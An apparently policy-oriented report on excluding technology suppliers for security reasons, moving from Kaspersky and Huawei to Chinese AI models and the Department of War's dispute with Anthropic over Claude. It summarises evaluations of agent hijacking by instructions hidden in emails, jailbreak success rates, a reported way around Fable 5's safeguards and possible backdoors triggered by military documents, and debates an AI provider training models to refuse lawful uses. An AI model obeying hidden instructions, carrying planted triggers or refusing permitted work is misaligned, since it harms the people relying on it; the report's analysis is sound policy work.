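Britain also depended heavily on Huawei. In July 2019 the company had an estimated 44 per cent of the full-fibre network market and 35 per cent of the mobile access network market, so a failure or an attack would have had wide effects. The Secretary of State concluded that these risks together significantly exceeded those from other vendors, and that only special restrictions could manage them. The notice does not accuse Huawei of planting anything.

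The UK government consulted Huawei and 35 network operators on its plans for a month in early 2022. The direction it then sent to the operators was more graduated than the American bans. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued directive on Huawei exclusion from 5G networks in UK*, the direction banned new Huawei equipment in 5G networks immediately and required operators to remove Huawei equipment from the network core by the end of 2023 and from 5G altogether by the end of 2027. It capped Huawei's share of full-fibre networks at 35 per cent.

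### Other regimes and where they stand

The US Department of Commerce can block private purchases as well as public ones. Its rules on foreign information technology, in 15 CFR part 791, cover products from anyone "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" a foreign adversary. The listed adversaries include China and Russia. To block a purchase, officials must establish that link and also find an undue or unacceptable risk. They weigh what the product can do, the likelihood and severity of harm, and whether conditions on the deal would reduce the risk. The rules don't cover an American company without such a link, even if its product is dangerous.

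Commerce used this power against Kaspersky in June 2024. DHS describes the resulting ban as broader than its own directive, because the company can no longer sell antivirus or other cybersecurity products in the United States. In 2018, the D.C. Circuit had stressed that everyone except the government could still buy them. The rules are still in force, and Commerce has since added bans on certain Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars.

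The European Union began with its non-binding 5G toolbox of January 2020. In it, member states and the European Commission agreed that each country should assess its suppliers and restrict risky ones, or exclude them where necessary, from the key parts of its network. The criteria came from a joint 2019 risk assessment: the likelihood that a non-EU state would interfere with the supplier, the supplier's ability to guarantee supply, and the quality of its products and security practices. Countries have applied the toolbox unevenly. According to BISI's *EU's Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology*, Sweden effectively excluded certain suppliers and France made operators seek authorisation, while many others relied mainly on guidance.

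In January 2026 the Commission proposed to make the core of the toolbox compulsory. Its revision of the Cybersecurity Act would require operators to phase out high-risk suppliers' components from key 5G assets, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 European Commission proposes mandatory phase out* (2026). The revision would also extend well beyond telecoms, to 18 critical sectors according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal new trade controls targeting high-risk suppliers* describes possible measures ranging from a full market ban to limits on data transfers, remote processing and outsourcing.

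The proposal is mainly about "non-technical" risk. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) gives the example of a foreign state pushing a supplier to disrupt a service or conceal vulnerabilities in a product. Under its own draft, the Commission would first designate countries. CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* lists grounds including laws on reporting vulnerabilities to the state in advance, a lack of legal remedies, and attacks that the state supports or tolerates. Suppliers with links to a designated country would then generally become high-risk suppliers.

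The plan met resistance over its cost. In October, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) reported that the heads of 17 European telecoms operators had warned that replacing equipment could drain the money for new networks. Both the operators and the newspaper's owner have an interest in the outcome, though the British experience suggests that replacement is slow. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (2026) reports that member states dropped the power to designate countries at the end of November. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) adds that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure. Member states still have to agree on a text with the European Parliament before the revision can become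 law.

Germany has let its interior ministry ban "critical components" from essential infrastructure since 2021. The ministry can consider whether a foreign government controls the manufacturer, whether the manufacturer has taken part in activities that harmed the security of Germany or its allies, and whether using the component fits the country's security policy. The 2021 law also made manufacturers declare that they were trustworthy. They could lose their trustworthy status by making false statements, giving too little help with security tests, or failing to report and fix flaws promptly. A revised law, in force since December 2025, keeps the power to ban components.

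In practice, Germany negotiated with its three largest mobile operators. In July 2024 they signed agreements with the ministry to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026, and to replace the two companies' network management software elsewhere by the end of 2029.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, is the closest of these regimes to American exclusion. It lets a public body exclude a supplier that it considers a threat to national security, though most bodies need a minister's agreement. Ministers can also put a supplier on a central debarment list, sometimes only for certain kinds of contract. A supplier can argue that it has dealt with the problem, but the Act does not define a threat to national security or list criteria for recognising one, so the supplier may not know what it needs to fix.

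### Six criteria

These decisions and rules draw on six criteria. The table leaves out the Procurement Act, which names none of them, and includes the factors that the Federal Acquisition Security Council weighs under FASCSA. "Partly" means that a criterion is used only indirectly or only in some decisions.

| Regime | Foreign control and legal compulsion | Access and privilege | Integrity and engineering quality | Reliability of supply | Candour and cooperation | Whether the risk can be mitigated |
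|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky directive and ban (2017) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Section 889 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Commerce rules, part 791 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| FASCSA Council factors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| UK Huawei designation (2022) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU 5G toolbox (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
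| EU proposal as published (2026) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| German component rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes (2021 law) | Yes |

Foreign control is the only criterion with an unqualified "Yes" in every row, and it was present in every decision against Kaspersky and Huawei. American officials have excluded a supplier because of foreign control and access, without any finding about the quality of its product. No supplier in these cases was excluded for poor quality alone. Britain knew about Huawei's poor engineering for years and responded with more inspection. These precedents therefore offer little direct support for excluding a domestic supplier, because the other criteria have so far only strengthened cases about a foreign state.

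The more access a supplier's product has, the more harm a compromised supplier could do, and officials often use access to decide which products to restrict. For this reason, section 889 exempts equipment that gives no visibility into user data, and European governments start their restrictions with the network core, which controls the rest of the network.

Reliability of supply is an awkward criterion because a government can cause the unreliability that it or an ally later cites. American sanctions caused Huawei's supply problems in Britain. The British concern was still reasonable, since an operator that cannot get spare parts has the same problem whoever caused it. But the supply problems were not evidence that Huawei was hostile, and the notice lists them as a separate reason.

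Honesty matters most where the buyer depends on the supplier to learn what is wrong with a product. Germany's 2021 law made honesty an explicit test, which a supplier of any nationality could fail through its own conduct. Elsewhere it has played a small part. Kaspersky's offers to cooperate did not help it, because the US government assumed that even an honest company could be forced to act.

### Judging the country or the company

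Commerce's rules begin with a list of countries, and the Commission wanted the same for Europe. The argument for a list is that if the danger comes from a state's power to legally compel any company under its jurisdiction, all those companies pose it, and studying each one separately wastes time. A list is also predictable, since buyers can check where a supplier is based before they sign. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity package questions answers* says that supply chain security is now a matter of dependencies and foreign interference as well as technical quality.

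A country list puts a maker of office printers in the same class as a maker of core network equipment unless another criterion separates them. It also turns a technical decision into a diplomatic one, and it can miss a company that is based in a friendly country but has engineers or servers in a hostile one.

Section 1634, the part of section 889 that names companies, and Britain's Huawei notice all target particular companies because of the country behind them. Germany considers who controls the particular manufacturer and how it has behaved. Section 4713 focuses most on the company itself, since foreign ownership alone cannot justify an exclusion under it. Officials who judge individual companies can consider a supplier's conduct and product, but they need evidence about each supplier and may face complaints that they have singled one out. Kaspersky made that complaint in court, arguing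 that Congress should have passed a general law against any security company that does business in Russia or has servers there.

A company can do little to change a risk judgment based on its home country. From 2018, Kaspersky moved much of its customers' data to Switzerland and opened centres where governments could review its source code. The US Commerce Department still banned the company in 2024 because it remained subject to Russian jurisdiction.

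## When does foreign ownership or control count against a model provider?

Foreign control of a model provider matters much less when an agency runs the model on its own machines than when it sends its prompts to a server in China. The Chinese providers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI release many of their models as "open-weight" models, meaning that anyone can download the weights. An agency can copy the weights onto its own machines, disconnect those machines from the internet and never deal with the provider again. Kaspersky's customers could never fully separate its antivirus software from the company in this way, because the software needed constant updates. Foreign control still matters somewhat for a downloaded model, because the provider trained it.

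### The measures against DeepSeek

On 4 February 2025, the head of Australia's Home Affairs department ordered government bodies to keep DeepSeek's products off their systems. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* quotes her reasons, which were the company's "extensive collection of data" and the exposure of that data to "extrajudicial" directions, meaning orders that bypass the courts. According to Verdict, the government said that the ban was based on risk, not on DeepSeek's Chinese origin. The distinction makes little difference for Chinese providers that keep their data in China, since they are all exposed to the same orders, but it would matter for one that collected no data.

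The Czech cyber agency, NÚKIB, published much fuller reasons that July in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), which begins with Chinese law. The National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation to support intelligence work and keep it secret. Rules from 2021 require technology manufacturers to report security flaws to a ministry within two days and forbid them to tell foreigners. NÚKIB also lists signs that DeepSeek is close to the state, such as its founder's presence at a symposium hosted by China's premier. Finally, it cites a long hacking campaign against the Czech foreign ministry, which it attributes to a group linked to Chinese intelligence. That campaign is evidence of China's aims rather than DeepSeek's conduct.

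NÚKIB's other grounds concern the product. DeepSeek's mobile app almost certainly collects everything a user types, and the company stores it on servers in China. The app sends some device data unencrypted and uses an outdated encryption method. Soon after DeepSeek launched its R1 model, outside analysts found one of its databases open to the public. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. A provider in any country could have these ordinary security failures, and a diligent one could fix them.

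NÚKIB's warning about DeepSeek mainly concerns espionage. NÚKIB also describes how the chatbot refuses to discuss the events at Tiananmen Square and repeats the Communist Party's line on Taiwan. It treats this slant as a sign that the state influences DeepSeek, but puts it "beyond the justification" for the warning.

NÚKIB's warning exempts DeepSeek's open-source models if the buyer runs them locally and they cannot contact the company's servers. NÚKIB describes the models' source code as "publicly available and analysable". Inspecting that code can ease concerns about a hidden connection to China, but it does little to address concerns about the model's behaviour, which comes from the weights. NÚKIB probably granted the exemption because it considered data transfer the main danger.

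NÚKIB also worried that buyers could use DeepSeek without knowing it, because another company's product can send requests to DeepSeek's servers without showing this on the screen. Larkfield's prime contractor would have the same problem if Larkfield switched its summarising tool to a cheaper model without telling anyone.

A Czech warning requires operators of important systems to rate the threat as "High" in their own risk assessments and decide what to do about it, which is milder than a ban. The government went further and banned DeepSeek's products in the state administration, as Radio Prague International's *Cyber Office warns against using products from Chinese company DeepSeek* reports. In September 2025 NÚKIB issued a broader warning about sending system and user data to China, whichever company collects it. CZ Defence's *China and Czech security* (2025) calls this the first open statement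 by the Czech state that it considers the Chinese environment structurally untrustworthy.

### The American ban and the stalled bill

In the United States, Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 bars the Department of War from using or acquiring "covered" AI. The ban names DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), it also extends to AI systems domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or subject to foreign influence or control. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reports that the ban also covers companies on certain government lists.

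The Department had 30 days from enactment to remove covered AI from its systems, according to ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI policy. Contractors may not use covered AI in their work for the Department. The law firm Freshfields compares the ban with section 889, the Huawei law, but says the AI ban applies only to the performance of defence and intelligence contracts, so a contractor could still use a DeepSeek model in its other business. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research and some national security work. Legis1 notes that a separate provision, section 6604, requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems.

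Section 1532 defines covered AI by who developed it, so on a plain reading it covers DeepSeek's weights even on a disconnected machine at the Pentagon. The Czech warning would allow that use.

Another proposal, U.S. Congress' *No Adversarial AI Act*, would extend the American approach to every federal agency. It would have the Federal Acquisition Security Council list "any artificial intelligence that is produced or developed by a foreign adversary". Agencies would then have to review the listed products and consider excluding them under section 4713, with exceptions for research, counterintelligence and critical missions. Members of Congress introduced House and Senate versions on 25 June 2025. The House version was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act*, and the Senate version had not advanced either.

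The bill covers more models than its rationale supports. ExecutiveGov describes it as a response to reports that DeepSeek and other companies with links to the Communist Party store American users' data in China, but the bill's list would include models that send no data anywhere. The bill also relies on section 4713, which does not let an agency exclude a supplier for foreign ownership alone. Unless Congress changed that rule, an agency would still need evidence about the particular product, and the list would mostly help it decide what to investigate.

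### What American tests of Chinese models found

The US government tests Chinese models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Five of its evaluations are relevant to the bans, but only some of them measured dangers to a buyer.

In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 only on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model attacked a simulated company network in which a full break-in takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. These results matter to anyone whose network a hacker might attack with Kimi K3, but they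 have little to do with procurement, because a hacker can download the model whether or not the Department of War buys it.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the same month, is more useful to a buyer. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so the results describe the model itself and not Z.ai's online service. One test measured "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. The report says that none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American ones. CAISI did not test the model for political slant.

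In May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability and cost. It used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI combined the results using a method from school examinations, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The method assumes that the model succeeds with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and is one half when ability equals difficulty. By this measure, V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. In its own paper, DeepSeek estimated the lag at three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out. CAISI's figure is probably better, because it included tests that were not public, which a developer can't easily train for.

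A lag of eight months is a reason to prefer another model, not to exclude this one.

For its December 2025 report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured the model's slant by asking it politically sensitive questions in four languages and counting how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The answers agreed with about 26 per cent of them in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An office that drafts letters in English might never notice the slant, but it would be strongest when an intelligence analyst used the model to summarise Chinese documents, which is also where it could do the most harm.

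In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords in the simulation. With a common "jailbreak", wording designed to get around a model's refusals, the same model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

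The Commerce Secretary announced these findings as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, which is a reason for some caution about how officials present the work. But some of CAISI's later results did not fit that message. It found that V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well.

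The GLM-5.2 result also weakens the case for judging a model's security by its country of origin. If Chinese origin made models susceptible to hijacking, GLM-5.2 should have been susceptible too. Susceptibility seems to depend much more on engineering, which an agency can test model by model.

### What survives on the buyer's own machines

If an agency downloads a Chinese model's weights and runs them on servers with no connection to the provider, only some of the grounds for a ban still apply.

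| Ground | Provider's app or servers in China | Downloaded weights on isolated machines |
|---|---|---|
| Data goes to China | Applies | Falls away |
| Provider must assist the state | Applies to data, service and future versions | Applies only to what the provider did before the download, and to later versions |
| Insecure app or database | Applies | Falls away |
| Political slant | Applies | Remains, so far as training put it in the weights |
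| Susceptibility to hijacking | Applies | Remains, if outsiders can get text in front of the model |
| Planted behaviour | Possible | Possible |

The duty to assist the state poses a different risk when the buyer downloads a model's weights than when it uses an online service. With an online service, Chinese intelligence could demand a particular ministry's prompts in response to the previous day's events. With downloaded weights, it would have had to arrange its interference before the provider published them, without knowing who would use the model or for what, which makes spying much harder. Sabotage is still conceivable, since a model could behave badly whenever it recognised, for example, a certain kind of military document. None of the five evaluations reports a search for planted behaviour, so they provide no evidence for or against this risk.

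A model that can search the web or run programs might send data out even if its provider has no access to the model. The Czech exemption requires only that the model cannot reach the servers of DeepSeek or its affiliates, so a cautious agency would also block any other outside connection that the task doesn't need.

Political slant is the ground most likely to survive, but also the hardest to fit into the American definition of supply chain risk. Under section 4713, officials would have to describe it as an unwanted function that someone "maliciously" introduced, or as manipulation of the agency's information. If a provider trains its model to avoid Tiananmen because Chinese regulators require it, the provider is acting deliberately, but hardly out of malice towards an American agency. If the model picked up the slant from Chinese websites, perhaps nobody acted deliberately. The word "manipulate"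 is broad and might cover the first case. An agency usually doesn't need to decide whether the definition applies, because it can decline to buy a model that gives misleading answers about Taiwan.

### What a nationality rule costs

An agency that is content to use American models through a provider or a cloud company would lose little capability under a ban on Chinese models, because the best American models were ahead in all of CAISI's overall comparisons. The agency may pay more, however. In CAISI's tests, V4 ranged from 53 per cent cheaper than its American rival to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the benchmark. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as leading American models with similar agentic abilities, though CAISI measured GLM-5.2 as clearly weaker than those models.

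Ruling out Chinese models mainly affects buyers who need to hold the weights themselves. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026, and Kimi K3 beat it at hacking tasks a month later. The December 2025 report compared Kimi K2 Thinking with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56 per cent of a set of software engineering problems, and gpt-oss solved 43 per cent. Kimi also scored higher on graduate-level science questions, by 84 per cent to 71, but gpt-oss won one of the two hacking tests, by 50 per cent to 40. Both models are now old and the gap will have changed, but a buyer who ruled out Chinese weights in mid-2026 was probably giving up the strongest model it could have downloaded.

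Running a model on its own machines is an agency's surest protection against a provider that might read prompts or switch off the service, but a nationality rule excludes some of the best models for this. An agency might reasonably accept that loss for a targeting system, but the Czech compromise seems more sensible for a tool that sorts public comments on a road scheme, provided someone checks the model's answers.

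### American providers as foreign suppliers

Every provider is foreign to most governments. European officials who apply the criteria in the EU's 5G toolbox to an American provider have to assess how likely a non-EU state is to interfere with it and whether the provider can guarantee supply. A US government action on 12 June 2026 illustrates this kind of risk.

That afternoon it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those in America and on Anthropic's own staff, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The French outlet ActuIA calls this the first known use of export controls on a large language model. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running.

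Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that this method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. This is the company's account, but who was right hardly matters to a foreign customer, because the service stopped within hours either way. Anthropic restored access at the end of June. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which might not reassure a foreign ministry.

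The European Commission said it was assessing the consequences for European users. According to the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, a Commission spokesman called for stronger European technology and said that contingency measures should not discriminate against partners. These statements fall well short of excluding American providers as security risks.

There are good reasons to treat Chinese and American providers differently. NÚKIB's case against DeepSeek rests partly on Chinese state hacking of Czech ministries and on Chinese laws that leave no room for independent judicial review. American providers can challenge their government in court, as Anthropic has done. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can, with the proper legal process, compel them to hand over data they control, even if it is stored in Europe. France's SecNumCloud certification for sensitive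 cloud services tries to prevent this by requiring protection from non-European law, including limits on foreign shareholdings. It certifies the cloud service rather than the model, so it can keep an agency's data out of reach of American authorities, but the company that trained the model may still be American.

A buyer that fears a government will compel a provider to interfere secretly with its product wants to inspect and isolate that product, while a buyer that fears an open order to stop service wants a second supplier or its own copy of the weights. A European agency in the second position will soon consider Chinese open-weight models, but choosing them may also expose it to political pressure. In August, Semafor relayed a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose a side in the AI competition between the United States and China.

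### Foreign investors in American providers

American model providers have raised large sums abroad. The Japanese group SoftBank is one of OpenAI's biggest investors, and state funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. Whether this amounts to foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) depends on what power the investments give these investors over the company.

Section 1532 mentions foreign influence or control alongside a list of four hostile countries, so the phrase most naturally means influence or control by one of those four. On that reading, a Japanese or Singaporean investor would not turn an American model into covered AI.

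The rules for American companies that handle classified information use a more careful test: whether a foreign interest has the power, directly or indirectly, to decide matters in a way that could expose that information or harm the company's work on classified contracts. A company under such power can often keep its clearance by limiting it, for example by transferring the foreign owner's voting rights to American citizens approved by the government. A passive investor with 3 per cent of the shares and no board seat would rarely be a problem under this test.

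Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing power, so a foreign state that hosts a provider's data centre, or pays for its next one, could have more influence over the provider than a voting shareholder. The state might delay a permit or threaten to withdraw funding. If the provider keeps its weights in that country, the state might seize the machines that hold them. An agency worried about foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) should therefore ask a provider where it stores its weights and who could halt its next training run, as well as who owns its shares.

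## What can a provider do to a model after delivery?

A provider's power over a delivered model depends mainly on who runs the machines that hold the weights. Ordinary use of a language model does not change its weights. To change how the model behaves, someone has to replace the weights or alter the software around them, such as a filter or the standing instructions that many services attach to every request. Both require access to the machines. Kaspersky had that kind of access to its customers' computers, but buyers of AI models can often choose whether to grant it.

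### Four ways to run a model

Larkfield, the invented firm, could run its summarising tool in four ways.

In the simplest arrangement, the tool sends each report to the provider's own servers. The provider can read the report unless the contract or the design of the service prevents it. It can also switch to a different version of the model overnight under the same product name, or stop serving requests. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for everyone within hours of a government order.

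A cloud company approved for government work can run the model instead. The provider hands over the weights, and the cloud company decides who can log in, which filters run and when to install a new version. In June 2025 the General Services Administration and the Department cleared Claude for this kind of use. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes the clearance as being at the highest levels of cloud certification below classified work.

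This arrangement protects the buyer only as far as the cloud company is independent of the provider. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) discloses that Google and Amazon Web Services, which both sell cloud computing, each own at least 10 per cent of Anthropic. The shares give these companies some influence over Anthropic and give Anthropic none over them, but a cautious buyer would still want to know about the shareholdings.

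The third option is to put the weights on a classified network with no outside connection. The provider cannot send commands to the model there, but its staff might still reach it when they come in to install or repair something. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting so that it could support classified projects.

Finally, Larkfield could download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. The company could also retrain the model or remove its refusals.

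The table shows what a provider could do in each case, leaving aside any behaviour it had planted in the weights beforehand.

| Arrangement | See prompts | Change behaviour in use | Add filters | Withdraw service | Withhold the next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own servers | Yes, unless contract or design prevents it | Yes, at any time | Yes | Yes, within hours | Yes |
| Third party's government cloud | Only if the cloud company passes them on | Only through a new version that the cloud company installs | Only with the cloud company's help | Not directly, but it can end the cloud company's licence | Yes |
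| Weights on an isolated classified network | No | No | Only before delivery | No, though it can end the licence and sue | Yes |
| Open weights run by the buyer | No | No | No | No | Yes, by not publishing it |

Some of these answers depend on details a buyer would have to check. A "government cloud" is closer to the provider's own servers if the provider's engineers keep administrator accounts on it. An isolated network is less isolated if someone regularly brings in uninspected software updates. Vendors also sometimes build in a licence check that stops a program after a certain date. Such a check would be in the software that runs the model, where an inspector can look for it, not in the weights.

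Unlike cutting off a service, ending a licence stops use of the model only if the licensee complies. A cloud company would normally stop offering the model when its licence ended, because it has a business to protect. But a military unit with the weights on its own machines could keep using them and leave the legal dispute for later.

### What the Department feared

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, set out the Department's case in a memorandum dated 2 March 2026. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. He described Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

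If Anthropic could do things like disable a targeting system during a battle, the Department would have had a strong case under either statute. Doing so would clearly be sabotage, and officials would not need to wait for it to happen.

Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that its role ends when it provides Claude to the Department or to a prime contractor. It said it cannot see the Department's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. It also cannot send a patch, as the maker of ordinary software would, because changing Claude means training a new model to replace the old one. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April the company told the D.C. Circuit the same thing and pointed out that the Pentagon could test its models before deploying them.

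The district court called this evidence "unrebutted", meaning that the government did not counter it in its filings. No outside expert seems to have inspected the systems. But the Department and its contractors run the machines, so they were best placed to find any connection Anthropic could use and show it to a judge. The court found nothing in the government's record that described, even in outline, how Anthropic could disable Claude or reach it through a backdoor.

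The memorandum's point about drift fails for a similar reason. New data changes Claude itself only through training, which produces a new model that the Department and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it operationally. Documents that the Department's own software feeds to Claude can change its answers, but Anthropic does not choose those documents. Engineers usually use "drift" to mean that a model's answers slowly get worse because the world changes and the model doesn't. The Department does face that problem. For example, a Claude model trained before a new aircraft enters service may know little about the aircraft's engines.

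Michael had other reasons to worry about interference during operations. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's two remaining restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, Michael took this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would leave its software running.

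It is reasonable to worry about a commander having to wait for a company to answer the telephone, but this differs from a remote switch because the call matters only if the commander feels bound by the contract. As for the executive's question, Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the operation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

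The Department's behaviour also fits poorly with fear of a switch. When Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he did not say that Claude was insecure or open to compromise. After the designation, the Department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Removing them from many systems overnight could also do serious harm, so the delay does not prove that officials were insincere. But six months is a long time to leave the products in place if officials expected Anthropic to use the switch.

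By the August ruling, the government had largely given up this part of its case. The district court wrote that the government had "backed away from the thrust" of its risk assessment, and recorded its concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. After that concession, the government could no longer point to anything technical that set Claude apart, and it relied on distrust of the company. The concession did not settle how risky black-box models are in general.

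Anthropic's answer has one gap, because its evidence concerned models deployed on the Department's systems. The ban also covered contractors, some of whom used Anthropic's technology to make products for the government. If Larkfield's programmers used the ordinary commercial service to write code, their requests might well go to machines that Anthropic controls. The commercial version has real-time safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. For that kind of use, a claim about remote access would have been much easier to support than Michael's claim about the battlefield.

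### The argument from future versions

The D.C. Circuit's answer did not depend on remote access. At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, invited the lawyers to set aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time". He said the government would still have a concern because the model is unpredictable. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), which reported the exchange, noted that this opacity is common to AI models.

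The D.C. Circuit's reasoning starts from Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". Some are specific, such as a bar on helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, while others are much broader. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document of principles. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan says the document makes the model balance helpfulness against avoiding harm and also respect values such as privacy and political freedom. Amodei has written that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

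A provider can change a model's general disposition to avoid harm with every release, without access to the Pentagon's machines. A buyer can ask for a list of blocked topics and check it, but it is far harder to check how such a disposition will affect a request to plan a strike, especially one that nobody thought to test.

The Department could in theory avoid this by keeping the model it already has, but Bot Mutiny quotes the court's reply that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A military that froze its models while its enemies upgraded theirs would fall behind within months. Axios' report of the hearing includes the same argument as a prediction that AI in three months "will be totally different from the AI of today".

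On this view, the provider cannot reach a version of the model after delivering it, but the Department has to come back for the next version, and the provider decides what that will be like. The definition of supply chain risk in section 4713 helps the government because it covers a product's design and production as well as its operation. Officials therefore do not have to show a live connection to the model if they can show that someone may manipulate it during training. The judges disagreed on the separate legal question of whether training a model to follow openly declared restrictions counts as manipulation.

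The argument also explains the Department's conduct better than the memorandum does. If officials were worried about what Anthropic would put into its next few models, a six-month withdrawal makes sense, because the danger would grow with each upgrade and with each contractor that built Claude into a product. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Lawfare describes a related concern in the California case, that Anthropic might build in guardrails without disclosing them. The majority described the problem as the "continued integration" of Claude into the Department's systems.

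Around April 2026, a few weeks after the designation, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model. These deployments support the court's point that agencies need new models. They also suggest that some parts of the government did not think a new Anthropic model was too dangerous to install.

This argument gives little basis for distinguishing Anthropic from other model providers. Every provider shapes each version of its model through training and could add restrictions to the next. If that were enough to make a provider a supply chain risk, the Department would have to exclude all of its AI suppliers, including whichever company replaces Anthropic. The Department therefore needs a further reason to expect that Anthropic in particular will use this power against it. The reason it gave was Anthropic's refusal to permit all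 lawful uses, together with the company's conduct during the negotiations. Those facts may or may not be enough, but they concern Anthropic's intentions and its contract, and its access adds little to them.

The claim that a military cannot keep an old model is also truer of some jobs than others. A team that defends networks against hackers who use the latest models probably needs the latest model too. Larkfield's mechanics would hardly notice if last year's model wrote their summaries. The majority accepted that the Secretary could make "a clean break" rather than inquire in detail into every contractor's uses. This saves a great deal of work but treats the two cases alike.

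The full D.C. Circuit may reconsider this reasoning. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### How dependence differs from remote access

A provider with remote access can change a model while people are using it. It could alter the model's answers in the middle of an operation, possibly without anyone noticing until afterwards. A provider that controls only the next version has to wait for the buyer to accept it. Until then, the old model runs as before, and the buyer can test the new version, refuse it and look for another supplier.

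Testing is quite effective against open restrictions. If a new Claude model refused to analyse satellite images of airfields, the Department would probably find out within days, and certainly before relying on it. Testing is much less effective against a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. In that case the two kinds of power differ less, because sabotage delivered inside an accepted version could take effect at any time.

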